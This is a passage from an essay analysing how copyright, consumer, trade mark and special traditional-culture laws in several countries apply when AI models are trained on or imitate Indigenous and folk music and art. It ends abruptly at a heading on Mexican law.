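Age is one possible dividing line, but governments disagree about whether an expression should qualify from its creation or only after some time. One version of the WIPO draft requires that people have passed it on for at least fifty years or five generations. Under the fifty-year test, a song written for a ceremony in 2026 would qualify in 2076 at the earliest. Until then, the composer would own it under ordinary copyright and could sell it to a publisher. Other versions cover expressions passed on within a single generation. They would protect the ceremonial song sooner, but they might also give the community a claim to a pop song whose composer meant to own it.

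Both risks appear in the case of the Zulu musician Solomon Linda. Dugeri recounts in *The Cannibalization of Culture* that Linda recorded *Mbube* in Johannesburg in 1939 and received two US dollars for the rights. American groups turned it into "Wimoweh" and then "The Lion Sleeps Tonight", and most of the royalties went to others. If the buyer had also needed the consent of a community body, Linda might have got a better deal. But that body would have had a veto over a song Linda based on his own childhood encounters with lions while herding cattle.

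Customary law offers a better test. If it required the artist to ask permission to use an element, that element belongs to the community, and the rest of the work belongs to the artist. Under this test, a clan keeps its designs and artists own their original formline drawings.

Fine-tuning complicates this. A formline artist who licenses a print allows copies of that print. If she licenses thirty of her own drawings to train a small style model, the model can produce new formline designs indefinitely, and other artists in the tradition will have to compete with it even though they never agreed to the license. A community could leave its members free to sell and license their work as usual, but ask them to consult the others before licensing it for training. Some artists would resent even that, particularly if the training fee were their best offer that year.

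### Shared traditions, diasporas and internal disagreement

Traditions often cross borders. In 2007, many Indonesians protested when a Malaysian tourism campaign used the folk song "Rasa Sayang", which people sing in both countries. In such cases, the WIPO draft would have states cooperate, or try to, with the communities concerned taking part where appropriate. It has no rule for cases where one community grants permission and another refuses.

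When several communities share a tradition, the chance of a licence depends heavily on how many of them must agree. Suppose five communities share a song, and each would license it with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of the others. If all five must agree, the chance of a licence is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If any one of them can grant it, the chance is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 per cent. The first rule gives every community a veto, while the second lets a developer who is refused by one community ask another. A compromise would let each community license recordings of its own singers, but let any of them block the use of sacred material. This would work reasonably well for controlling copies of recordings but badly for controlling imitation of a style, because a model trained on one village's recordings can imitate its neighbours' singing too.

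Diasporas are hard to place in a scheme that relies on states. Bhangra comes from Punjab, which the partition of 1947 divided between India and Pakistan. In the 1970s and 1980s, British Punjabi musicians in places like Southall and Birmingham turned it into amplified dance music. Neither India nor Pakistan has an obvious right to speak for these musicians. Under the WIPO draft, the musicians would probably depend on Britain to treat them as a local community or add them as other beneficiaries. Musicians in Punjab might object, and they might be right, since the British bands built on their songs.

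Members of a community also disagree with one another. For example, a language group might have forty hours of recorded stories. Some members might want to train a speech model on them so that children can practise the language, while others might not want a machine to use their grandmothers' voices. A vote would settle the matter quickly, but it would let people with no relatives on the recordings outvote the families of the people recorded.

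A group that refuses to allow training can still consent next year, but consent is much harder to withdraw, because the model's weights keep what the model learned and other people may have copies. This favours refusal while the group is still arguing. Delay can also do permanent harm, though, if the last fluent speakers are in their eighties. The group can avoid much of this dilemma by recording them now, keeping control of the recordings, and deciding about training later.

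### Traditions with no governing body

No council of elders can license blues, Romani music or flamenco, which all developed among people whom their societies treated badly. Black musicians in the American South created the blues around the end of the nineteenth century. Roma live all over Europe and play very different music in Hungary, the Balkans and Spain. Romani organisations exist, but none has recognised authority over all these musicians.

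Andalusia's 2007 statute of autonomy gives the regional government exclusive responsibility for preserving and promoting flamenco as Andalusian heritage. UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, added flamenco to its heritage list in 2010 and recognised that the Gitanos, Spain's Roma, played an essential part in its development. But the regional government answers to all Andalusian voters, most of whom are not Gitanos, and has no mandate from Gitanos in Madrid or Barcelona.

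Several frameworks leave these traditions out. The movement for Indigenous data sovereignty holds that Indigenous Peoples should govern data about themselves. Both it and the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples are designed for Indigenous Peoples, a category that doesn't usually include Roma or Black Americans. The narrow version of the WIPO draft would cover these groups only if a government counted them as "local communities", a term the draft doesn't define. The wider version would cover them only where a government chose to add them, so Romani music could be protected in Hungary but not in Slovakia. UNESCO's heritage convention is open to any kind of community, but it gives communities no right to refuse a use of their traditions or be paid for it, and the United States never joined it.

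Recognising these groups as beneficiaries might still not be enough. One version of the WIPO draft excludes expressions that are "widely known or used outside the community". Under this clause, the popularity of the blues would count against the people who created it, even though it became popular partly because record companies sold it around the world, often while paying the musicians very little.

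Copyright protects individual blues, Romani and flamenco musicians, and their heirs for a time. It helps them if a model reproduces a particular song or recording, but not if the model generates large numbers of new twelve-bar blues. The best available representative may be an association or fund that musicians set up themselves. It could collect money and object to false claims of origin, but it would have a much weaker case for granting or refusing permission on behalf of everyone who plays the blues.

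### The case for leaving culture unowned

The difficulty of finding an owner may mean that nobody should own a tradition. The anthropologist Michael F. Brown made the best-known argument of this kind in *Who Owns Native Culture?* (2003). He took Indigenous grievances seriously but doubted that broad property rights in culture would resolve them. Cultures constantly borrow from one another, so a law that gives each culture an owner needs officials to decide where one culture ends and another begins. Brown preferred that disputes be negotiated case by case.

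Some musical genres developed through borrowing. Dugeri describes juju and fuji, two Nigerian genres, as hybrids of local and Western music. Flamenco has Gitano, Andalusian and other roots. If each source had been able to demand a licence, some of this music might never have existed. The public domain also gave new musicians free material to work with.

Ownership can also stop a tradition from changing, because whoever controls it can declare a young artist's experiment improper. Afsana Mirzazada, an Azerbaijani official who supports protection, said at a symposium in China in September 2026 that the law should prevent misuse while letting traditions evolve, according to Xinhua's *International symposium explores new approach to folklore protection* (2026). Some versions of the WIPO draft address this risk with an exception for original works that borrow from traditional expressions, but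 such an exception might cover most of what communities complain about. Izquierdo and McGee record that Niger's delegate said in 2024 that the detailed exceptions then under discussion would ruin the rights they limited.

The law professors Anupam Chander and Madhavi Sunder gave the standard reply in "The Romance of the Public Domain" (2004). They objected to the belief that a resource "open to all by force of law" will benefit everyone equally (quoted in UC Davis School of Law's *Washington Post Blog Discusses Paper by Professors Chander, Sunder*). In practice, people with more knowledge, wealth and power can exploit it better. The collector Laura Boulton, for example, earned money from recordings of songs that were free for her to take. She gathered about thirty thousand recordings from communities around the world between the 1920s and the 1960s, and sold licences to commercial labels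 until 1986. Dugeri notes that Boulton understood copyright well but did not get the necessary permissions from the Indigenous contributors.

Property rights would not necessarily protect a community's traditions either. Chander and Sunder recall in *Who Pays For the Public Domain?* that Hawaiian chiefs and commoners lost much of the land fairly quickly after the kingdom introduced Western-style land titles in 1848 and soon allowed sales to foreigners. A community that could sell the rights to its songs outright might lose them the same way. It would be safer to let the community license its traditions for limited periods but never sell them.

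The legal scholar Ruth Okediji rejects the choice between property and a single public domain for everything. *Traditional Knowledge and the Public Domain* (Okediji, 2018) argues that the public domain, properly applied, does not prevent the protection of traditional knowledge, and proposes a public domain designed for such knowledge. *Is the Public Domain Just?* (Okediji, 2022) argues that property and the public domain both depend on disrupting the places, people and cultures that stand in their way. The historical claim is persuasive, since communities seldom agreed to release their songs to the world. But it leaves open who should decide, on a community's behalf, which songs are free to use.

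### Imitation by machine

Brown's argument and Chander and Sunder's both predate ChatGPT by nearly two decades, and generative models weaken parts of each. Borrowing used to take effort. A guitarist who wanted to play flamenco spent years learning it, often from flamenco players, who might earn something from the lessons. A person who types "flamenco" into a generator needs no teacher and gets a track within minutes. This involves less exchange than Brown's picture of mixing cultures implies, though a young Romani producer can use the same generator to make something new.

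AI image generators could also freeze a tradition. They tend to produce stereotypes, as they did with Ngunnawal art and Mughal miniatures. If such pictures flood the market, a tradition with no owner could become as fixed as one controlled by a strict council of elders.

Chander and Sunder's point about unequal power applies very well to training large models, which few companies can afford. It applies less well to using them, since anyone can prompt a generator, and a community can train its own small style model on a handful of pictures. Chander and Sunder are also concerned with who gains, so their argument supports payment more directly than a right to refuse. The custodians of the Wandjina object to the misuse of an ancestral being, so they need an argument from their own law and beliefs.

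Brown's objection is strongest against rights over style. If a right that could stop ChatGPT from drawing goannas in dots applied to everyone, it might also stop a painter from a neighbouring community. Lawmakers could avoid this by regulating only the training of commercial models. The objection has little force against a ban on false claims of origin, since artists can learn from ancient Wandjina art without passing off their own pictures as examples of it. It is also weak against protecting secret songs, which their keepers never offered to the public.

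One exception in the WIPO draft would permit "the creation of an original work [of authorship]" that borrows from traditional expressions. If governments keep the bracketed words, a picture that ChatGPT produced from a one-line prompt would probably fall outside the exception in countries where only a human can be an author. If they delete the words, a developer could argue that every new picture its model generates is an original work.

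## Claims under copyright, trade mark and consumer law

A choir that has chosen someone to speak for it may have a claim under ordinary law. It has the best chance against the fourth use, presenting output as the community's own work, because consumer law forbids deceiving buyers regardless of who owns the tradition. Copyright covers the third use, reproducing a particular song or design, but only if the work is recent enough to be protected and the copyright holder is willing to sue. The law on the first use, copying recordings or pictures into a training set, varies by country. The second use, imitating a style without copying any particular work, is legal almost everywhere.

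### Expression and style

Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves ideas, methods and styles free for anyone to use. Most countries have accepted this rule through TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Painting country from above in ochre dots is a method, while one painter's arrangement of dots, tracks and waterholes is expression. ChatGPT used the method to produce its two goannas but, as far as anyone has shown, did not copy any painter's arrangement.

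The line between a style and a protected work is harder to draw in music. In 2018, a US appeals court upheld an award of about US$5.3 million to the family of the soul singer Marvin Gaye because "Blurred Lines", by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, infringed the copyright in one of his songs. A dissenting judge objected that the decision let the family copyright a musical style. In 2024, another appeals court ruled for the singer Ed Sheeran, treating a common chord progression and its syncopated rhythm as building blocks that any songwriter may use. A tradition's scales, rhythms and vocal techniques are mostly such building blocks, so a community would be unwise to count on the Gaye ruling.

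The Gaye family could also name a composer and produce a score. Claims over many traditional songs fail before a court compares the works, because nobody knows who composed the song, nobody wrote it down, or the composer died so long ago that copyright has expired. A clan that owns a song under its own law does not thereby become its author under copyright law.

Australian courts accept paintings of inherited designs as original works, so an artist who paints one today holds copyright in the painting. But the copyright covers only what the artist contributed, and the artist can license it without asking the clan. Terry Yumbulul, an artist from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, signed a licence that let the Reserve Bank put his Morning Star Pole, a sacred object, on a ten-dollar note. AustLII's *Copyright and other protections* recounts that his community severely criticised him for exceeding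 his authority. He went to court, arguing that he would not have authorised the licence if he had fully understood it. In 1991 the court accepted that he had mistakenly expected limits like those of customary law, and that copyright did too little for communal claims, but it upheld the licence. An AI developer with a licence signed by an artist would be in much the same position as the bank.

### Rights in recordings and performances

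A recording has its own copyright, separate from any copyright in the song. It usually belongs to whoever arranged the recording, such as a label or a collector, or to an archive that later acquired the rights. In the United States, an unpublished field recording from 1935 stays protected until February 2067, even if the song was already in the public domain when it was recorded. An archive that holds the rights can stop a developer from copying the recording, or license it without asking the singers' descendants.

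The recording right covers only the sounds on the tape. US law expressly allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates an old one, however closely. New AI-generated audio with the same harmonies and vocal tone therefore probably doesn't infringe the right, although the developer may have infringed it by copying the tape for training.

The WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty of 1996 also covers people who perform "expressions of folklore", so singers are protected even if they didn't compose the song. They can object to unauthorised copying of their recorded performance, ask to be named on it, and oppose distortions that harm their reputation. These rights last at least 50 years under the treaty, but they belong to the individual singers, many of whom signed them away or made their recordings before their country recognised these rights. Since 2005, Australian law has generally made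 performers part-owners of new recordings of their live performances, which helps choirs that record their songs now.

If an archive owns the copyright in a choir's old tapes, the choir's adviser could ask it to transfer that copyright to a community trust before anyone sues. Some archives won't know whether they own it. In March 2026, Australia's parliament passed a scheme for orphan works, which are works whose copyright owners nobody can identify or find. IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities* describes the scheme. Old field tapes are typical orphan works, but the missing owner is usually the collector, and the community may still know who is singing.

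### The carpets and the dress fabric

*Minding Culture* (Janke, 2003) describes a case that began in the early 1990s, when a salesperson from a Sydney carpet shop asked an Indigenous arts association whether the shop's "Aboriginal carpets" were authentic. The association's staff recognised paintings and prints by several prominent artists. Indofurn, a Perth importer, had brought in about 200 carpets from Vietnam, some of which sold for more than A$4,000. One copied a print by Banduk Marika of the Rirratjingu clan from a portfolio that Australia's National Gallery had produced for schools. After production had started, Indofurn wrote to the association with a cheque for A$750. The artists refused permission and sued.

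The court ruled for the artists in *Milpurrurru v Indofurn* (1994) and awarded about A$188,000 in total. The importer was liable even though the carpet makers had altered some of the designs. The judge considered the consequences under Aboriginal law when calculating damages. Marika had told the court she feared her family would think she had approved the carpets without their knowledge and would stop trusting her with important images.

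An artist could rely on this ruling if an image generator reproduced her painting with a few details changed, and she could ask for damages that reflect her standing in her clan. She would still need to show that the output reproduced a substantial part of her own painting. If Indofurn had commissioned new designs in a generic Arnhem Land style, it would have owed the artists nothing under copyright.

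Two years later, the painter John Bulun Bulun sued R & T Textiles over dress fabric that copied his *Magpie Geese and Water Lilies at the Waterhole*. The company had imported about 7,600 metres of the fabric and sold 4,231. It admitted infringement at once, withdrew the fabric and consented to permanent injunctions. George Milpurrurru, the most senior Ganalbingu man and an artist in the carpets case, continued with a second claim, that his people also owned the copyright. The Federal Court of Australia dismissed that claim in 1998.

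However, the judge, John von Doussa, held that Bulun Bulun owed his people a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty, because they had let him use their ritual knowledge in the painting. This duty required him to respect their law when exploiting the painting and to act against infringers. Since he had sued, the clan needed no further remedy. If he had refused, the clan could have asked the court to let it sue in his place.

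This is probably the most useful idea in the Australian cases for a community facing an AI generator, because the clan may be able to sue a developer when the artist can't afford to or won't. The clan's claim still depends on an artist's copyright, so it doesn't cover old designs or style. It is also unclear what happens when an artist sells training rights against the clan's wishes. A court might restrain a developer that knew about the breach, but that would extend the ruling.

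Bulun Bulun's evidence suggests how clan law might treat such a sale. He said that he would need to consult widely before licensing the painting for mass production like that of the fabric, but probably not before letting a publisher print it in an art book. Training a generator that can make any number of pictures looks much closer to mass production than to printing the painting in a book.

### "The Lion Sleeps Tonight"

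Solomon Linda's 1939 song *Mbube*, the basis for "The Lion Sleeps Tonight", had a known composer and date, unlike most traditional songs. Linda sold his rights and died poor in 1962. The journalist Rian Malan estimated in *Rolling Stone* in 2000 that the song had earned US$15 million from its use in Disney's *The Lion King* alone.

The family's lawyers based their claim to the song on a British statute of 1911 that applied across the empire. Under this act, a copyright that an author had sold returned to the author's heirs 25 years after the author's death, which in Linda's case meant 1987. In 2004, his estate sued Disney in South Africa for about US$1.6 million. Disney had licensed the song from the publisher Abilene Music, which settled in 2006. The heirs received payment for past uses, a share of future royalties and a credit for Linda as co-composer. The amount is confidential, and no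 court ruled on the lawyers' argument.

Families elsewhere in the former British Empire may hold similar rights in songs that a relative sold before their country replaced the 1911 act. They could use such a right to object to a generated track that repeats the tune. But the right ends when the song's copyright expires, even if its author is famous. In South Africa, where copyright lasts for 50 years after the author's death, *Mbube* entered the public domain at the end of 2012.

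The song also gave its name to a style of Zulu choral singing. Linda's heirs never had a claim to mbube as a style, and neither do the choirs that sing it. Using AI to generate a thousand new mbube songs creates no copyright liability to the heirs or the choirs unless one of the new songs copies a protected song.

### Training in the United States

No American statute specifies whether a developer may train AI on copyrighted works without permission. Judges decide case by case whether such training is fair use, a defence that depends on factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

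In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco largely ruled for developers. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay US$1.5 billion, roughly US$3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. In *Kadrey v Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that developers would often lose if claimants could show that a model floods the market with competing works. An earlier decision, *Thomson Reuters v Ross* (2025), had rejected fair use, but that system searched legal material and didn't generate new text. None of these trial rulings binds other judges.

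Alsup's distinction gives a community a reason to find out how a developer obtained its recordings, since copying from a pirate site is much harder to defend than copying a purchased album. But the settlement covered only books whose owners had registered them in time with the US Copyright Office, a condition hardly any village recordings would meet. American law also limits fixed statutory damages, which claimants can receive without proving their losses, to works registered early enough.

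Many Indigenous artists fear the flooded markets that Chhabria describes, but his argument only helps someone who already has a copyright claim. A formline artist whose prints are in a training set could use it and point to thousands of cheap generated prints as evidence. The peoples who share formline could not use it, even if the same prints reduced sales for all their artists.

### Training in the European Union and the United Kingdom

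European Union law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, including for commercial purposes. Rights-holders can opt out, except when research bodies do the mining for scientific research. In *Kneschke v LAION*, a photographer sued LAION, the non-profit whose image lists Stability AI used. A Hamburg court ruled in 2024 that LAION could download his picture to check it against its caption, and an appeals court agreed in December 2025. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs.

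Only a rights-holder can opt out of data mining. A community whose designs are in the public domain has no right to reserve, so only the photographer who took pictures of those designs can decide whether a developer may mine the pictures.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, a Munich court limited what the mining exception covers. GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, showed that ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model's weights contained copies of the lyrics, and that the exception permits analysing works but not storing them in a model. It also held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for the output.

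This is a first-instance ruling, but it is the most helpful one in these cases for musicians who write new songs within a tradition. A Romani songwriter whose lyrics a model reproduces could make the same argument without proving exactly how the developer obtained them. The ruling does not cover an inherited song that is not under copyright, even if the model reproduces every word.

One week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite answer to the same technical question. British law permits text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs a licence. But Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stable Diffusion was trained in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an unlawful copy that Stability had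 brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this argument because the weights didn't store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over generated pictures that carried its watermark.

The importer in the carpets case lost because the artists' pictures were on the carpets. On Smith's reasoning, an importer could freely bring in a model trained abroad on the same pictures, unless the model stored them. Australian judges don't have to follow an English ruling, but they might find it persuasive. A German judge would probably start with what the model can reproduce, so the near-copy tests described earlier would be relevant.

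In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception with an opt-out, much like the European one, but backed away from it after protests from musicians and other artists.

### Training in Australia

Australia has no general fair use defence and no exception for text and data mining, so a company that copies protected songs there to train a commercial model generally needs permission. The largest developers avoid this requirement by training abroad, where Australian copyright doesn't apply to the copying.

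The government's position has shifted in 2026. In April, it repeated that it was not considering a text and data mining exception, as Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) records. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that using Australian work without the artist's control, including over its price, was theft. In September, Senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation papers that were inconsistent with these statements.

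Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) sets out the two options in those papers. Under one, a developer that had struck deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian material that its owner hadn't "digitally protected". Under the other, the developer would sign deals with collecting societies and similar organisations, and those deals would also cover people in the same industry who had never joined. Under either option, creators who objected would have to protect their work digitally. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), a group of rights-holders' organisations, told Albanese in a November letter that such schemes would leave creators with a tiny fraction of their work's value. The government says it is still consulting.

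Either option would serve tradition-holders badly. Elders can't add digital protection to a recording hosted on a university's website. An agreement with the music industry might also treat a ceremonial song like any other track and include permission to use it.

The parliamentary Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence tabled its final report on 24 November 2026. Bledsoe (2026), in *WTF now?! #62*, summarises its copyright chapter. The committee said permission before use should be the priority and creators must be paid. It wanted big AI developers to train their models in Australia under stronger copyright law, and it called for more protection of the cultural authority of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. In a dissent, Pocock asked for a three-year pause on copyright reform.

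Recommendation 31 is for the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that don't comply. Bansal (2026) points out in *AI is learning from creators' work* that the report doesn't say how payment would work. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* also stresses that the recommendations aren't law. Bansal expects draft legislation in early 2027.

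According to Bledsoe, the committee wants to require developers to deal commercially with any Australian rights-holder who is "identifiable and accessible". That suits a publisher with a licensing department, but it would do little for a clan whose songs have no copyright owner, or have only an anthropologist who has since died recorded as their owner. The recommendation's reference to language models is also awkward, since many of the complaints concern pictures and music.

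Shine Lawyers has been investigating a class action against developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic since 20 November. Bansal notes that the lawsuit would be based on the lack of consent, while a payment scheme assumes that training may go ahead if it is paid for. But a copyright class action would include tradition-holders only if they owned copyright in something the developers copied, and the lawyers would probably have to show that some of the copying happened in Australia.

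### False claims of origin

A claim about false origin avoids most of these difficulties, because the claimant only has to show that a seller told buyers something untrue about who made the goods. The claimant does not have to prove what was in the training set, find an author or show that copyright has not expired.

In *ACCC v Birubi*, Australia's consumer regulator took the souvenir wholesaler Birubi Art to court. Birubi had sold more than 50,000 boomerangs, didgeridoos and other items to shops around the country between July 2015 and November 2017, according to WIPO's *Australian court clamps down on the sale of fake Aboriginal souvenirs*. The items' designs and labels suggested that Aboriginal people had painted or made them, but Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that they came from Indonesia. In October 2018, the Federal Court found that Birubi had misled consumers. The penalties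 came to A$2.3 million. According to Terri Janke and Company's *ACCC v Birubi* (2019), the ruling has consequences for any manufacturer that presents its goods as Indigenous-made.

An Etsy seller who offers generated prints as "authentic Aboriginal art" is in a similar position to Birubi. The regulator can bring the case at public expense, so a community doesn't first need to settle who speaks for it. But a penalty goes to the government rather than to the artists, and there may be nothing to collect from Birubi because, as Arts Law, a legal service for artists, noted, it was already in liquidation. R & T Textiles also collapsed before its case ended, and Indofurn was wound up after losing. Large AI developers can pay, but sellers of fake goods are often small firms or anonymous accounts.

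Consumer law applies only to conduct in trade. There are no reports that the Facebook pages with the fake Wandjina painting sold prints of it. A regulator might argue that a page earning advertising money is trading, but this would be a harder case to make than one against a souvenir shop.

In the United States, the Indian Arts and Crafts Act of 1990 makes it illegal to sell goods in a way that falsely suggests that Native Americans made them. For serious first offences, an individual faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to US$250,000. Tribes, individual artists and Native arts organisations can also sue, and may claim triple damages or at least US$1,000 for each day of the violation. In 2023, a court sentenced Cristobal Rodrigo to two years in prison for selling carvings from the Philippines as the work of Alaska Native artists. The act covers only members of federally or state-recognised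 tribes and artisans certified by a tribe, so Māori or Yolngu artists can't use it against an American seller. Because it applies to goods, it is unclear whether it covers a generated file or song.

Passing off, a claim in British and Commonwealth law, protects a trader's reputation. The claimant must show goodwill among customers, a misrepresentation and damage. A village choir that sells albums could use it against an uploader who releases AI-generated chants under the choir's name. Several producers can share goodwill. In 2014, an English appeals court upheld an order that stopped an American company from selling yoghurt made in the United States as "Greek yoghurt". By analogy, the weavers of one region might jointly protect the name of their cloth. But a group that performs only in ceremonies has no customers and therefore no goodwill in the legal sense.

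Trade marks can also protect names and symbols. The Navajo Nation, which has registered "Navajo" for several kinds of goods, sued the clothing chain Urban Outfitters in 2012 over products sold under that name. They settled in 2016 and announced a plan to collaborate on authentic jewellery. Registering its name gives a community a claim against a seller who puts that name on AI-generated designs, but not against one who uses the designs without it.

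Certification marks help buyers recognise genuine work. Since 1958, Canada's Igloo Tag has identified art by Inuit makers. Australia tried a national Label of Authenticity around 2000, but few artists took it up and it soon lapsed. A mark is only as reliable as the body that checks the makers. Sellers can also still offer AI-generated pictures without a mark, and buyers who have never heard of the mark won't notice that it is missing.

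The Productivity Commission's November 2022 report, the source of the Australian sales figures given earlier, also found that non-Indigenous makers received well over half of spending on Indigenous-style souvenirs and similar goods in 2019–20. The American data is much worse. In 2011, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that nobody knew the size of the market or how much of it was fake. The board responsible for the Indian Arts and Crafts Act had received about 650 complaints over five years and referred 117 for investigation, but none had led to a case in federal court.

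Honest labelling, such as "AI-generated print, inspired by Aboriginal art", defeats nearly all of these claims. As Arts Law pointed out after the Birubi penalty, selling fake Aboriginal art remains legal if the seller doesn't mislead anyone about its authenticity. American law works in the same way. In *Native American Arts v Waldron* (2005), an appeals court let stand a verdict for a dealer who had sold jewellery under names such as "Navajo" and "Zuni Bear". The court observed that non-Indian makers may advertise their work's similarity to Indian jewellery if they don't confuse customers about its origin.

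Labelling a product "inspired by" a tradition isn't a complete defence, because courts look at the whole impression. If a shop displayed its prints under a sign reading "Aboriginal Art" beside an invented artist's biography, small print on the back of the prints wouldn't protect it. However, a careful seller can avoid such mistakes and still compete with the people who keep the tradition. Australia has promised a separate law for First Nations cultural expressions, partly to close that gap.

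## National and regional laws made for traditional culture

Several countries have special, or sui generis, laws for traditional culture. These laws give tradition-holders rights that don't depend on finding an author, so they can cover a song that is three centuries old. Kenya's and Mexico's laws also cover some imitations that copy no particular work. As written, they address most of what communities complain about in generative AI. But there seems to be no reported case of anyone using a special law against an AI developer, and Mexico's disputes with fashion companies suggest that bad publicity has achieved more than the statute.

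### How six laws differ

| Law | Registration | Rights-holder | Duration | What it controls | Main exceptions | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama, Law 20 (2000) | Required | Indigenous peoples, through their congresses or traditional authorities | No expiry | Commercial use; industrial copying of crafts and dress | Folk-dance groups; some small non-Indigenous craft makers | Fines, seizure |
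| Ghana, Copyright Act (2005) | Not required | The president, in trust for the people | No expiry | Reproduction, adaptation, communication to the public | Private use, teaching and other copyright exceptions | Fines, prison |
| Swakopmund Protocol (2010) | Not required | Local and traditional communities | While the expression meets the criteria | Reproduction, adaptation, broadcasting, use for gain | Customary use; teaching, private use, news | Mostly left to national law |
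| New Zealand, Haka Ka Mate Attribution Act (2014) | Not required | Ngāti Toa Rangatira | No expiry | Credit for one haka | Performance, education, criticism, news | A court declaration |
| Kenya, Act 33 (2016) | Optional | The community or its customary custodians | While the expression meets the criteria | Reproduction, recording, adaptation, derivative works, trade | Customary use; research and private use, in unclear terms | Injunction, damages, profits, apology; fines, prison |
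| Mexico, federal law (2022) | Optional | Indigenous and Afro-Mexican peoples and communities | No expiry | Almost any use, including close imitation | Members' personal use | Withdrawal from sale, compensation; fines, prison |

The Swakopmund Protocol is an agreement among members of ARIPO, an intellectual property office for a group of African states. It took effect in 2015 and binds only the countries that join it. Zambia implemented it through the *Protection of Traditional Knowledge, Genetic Resources and Expressions of Folklore Act* (2016), which requires prior informed consent.

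Only Panama makes registration a condition of the right. The Guna people registered the *mola*, a panel of layered cloth, in 2002. Registration lets sellers check what they may not copy and saves a community from proving ownership again in every dispute. But an unregistered tradition has no protection, and a public register full of pictures would make good training data. Kenya's act avoids both problems, because registration there confers no rights and doesn't require a community to disclose anything publicly.

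Some communities reject registration on principle. In *De Oaxaca a Hidalgo*, Luna (2026) recalls that in 2015 the French designer Isabel Marant used embroidery almost identical to that of Santa María Tlahuitoltepec, a Mixe town in southern Mexico. The community replied that the Mixe were a living culture, not a product for anyone to register.

Ghana gives the state the rights to folklore, which makes clear who can authorize its use but restricts Ghanaians as well as foreigners. A band in Accra that wants to adapt a folk song commercially needs permission from the National Folklore Board and may owe a fee, just as a foreign AI company would.

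New Zealand's act protects a single work, the haka *Ka Mate*, which Te Rauparaha, a chief of the Ngāti Toa tribe, composed around 1820. Anyone who publishes it commercially, communicates it to the public or shows it in a film must credit him. The tribe can't refuse a use or demand payment, and a court can only declare that someone should have given the credit. Performances are exempt. When protesters against Covid vaccination performed *Ka Mate* in 2021, Ngāti Toa could only ask them to stop. An AI-generated video that contains the haka would need the credit, but a new chant in the same style wouldn't.

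### Maasai chants under Kenya's act

Suppose a developer trains a commercial music generator on recordings of Maasai chants. Kenya's act, in the version WIPO publishes with amendments up to 2018, protects songs, dances, stories, designs, body painting and names. For the chants to qualify, the Maasai would have to show that they have handed the chants down, that the chants are part of their identity and that people distinctively associate the chants with them.

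The act doesn't mention AI, but copying expressions for training probably counts as a regulated use. Section 18 requires consent to reproduce an expression, record it "through any process" or transform it. Section 37 also makes it a crime to use expressions without authorisation to develop "any goods or service" in the course of trade, a description that fits a commercial music generator well.

The act also removes one of the hardest problems of proof, which is tracing the source a model learned from. Unlike copyright, it gives the community rights in the chants no matter who recorded them, so evidence that the model learned the chants could be enough.

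Section 19 makes exceptions for non-commercial purposes such as teaching, educational research and private use, and a developer might argue that its work counts as research. But the section also requires users to obtain prior informed consent, which, read literally, cancels the exceptions. A Kenyan judge would have to reconcile the two, so a university that wants to train a Maa speech model would be wise to get consent first.

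A new chant that imitates the style without copying a known song is a harder case. The act requires consent for derivative works, which include any "intellectual creation or innovation" based on a cultural expression. This covers much more than copyright does. The act also protects traditional knowledge, including skills and know-how, so a singing technique might qualify. But the Samburu, who are closely related to the Maasai, sing in similar ways, and a court might find that a shared technique isn't distinctively Maasai. A developer could also argue that a track made from a one-line prompt isn't anyone's intellectual creation.

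If the generator reproduces a particular chant, the claim is straightforward because Section 18 covers both the copy and its online transmission. The holders can ask a court for an injunction, damages, the infringer's profits and a public apology. The act doesn't settle whether the developer or the person who typed the prompt is responsible.

The act deals best with false claims of origin. It gives communities a permanent right not to have expressions falsely attributed to them. A Kenyan counterpart of the fake Wandjina painting would infringe that right even if it copied no real painting. A seller who falsely suggests that a community endorses goods or services faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to two million shillings (about US$15,500), or both.

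A little-known offence in section 37 might cover small style models. The section forbids making or possessing "any contrivance" for exploiting unauthorised expressions. An add-on file that exists only to imitate Maasai beadwork is arguably such a contrivance, though the drafters were presumably thinking of physical equipment.

Most of the fines would be too small to matter to a large developer, but the fine for trading in unauthorised expressions could be significant because it can reach 500,000 shillings for each item. If a court counted each of 1,000 recordings as an item, the maximum would be 500 million shillings, or nearly US$4 million. But the same sentence of the act also sets a maximum of one million shillings, without explaining when each limit applies.

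The drafting is careless elsewhere too. The minister may grant a compulsory licence when the owners of traditional knowledge refuse to license it, but only with the owners' consent. One section makes unregistered licences void, while the next makes them voidable if the user fails to file a copy. WIPO Lex marks the 2018 version of *The Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expressions Act* (2016) as superseded, so an adviser should check these provisions against the current text before relying on them.

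### Otomí embroidery under Mexico's law

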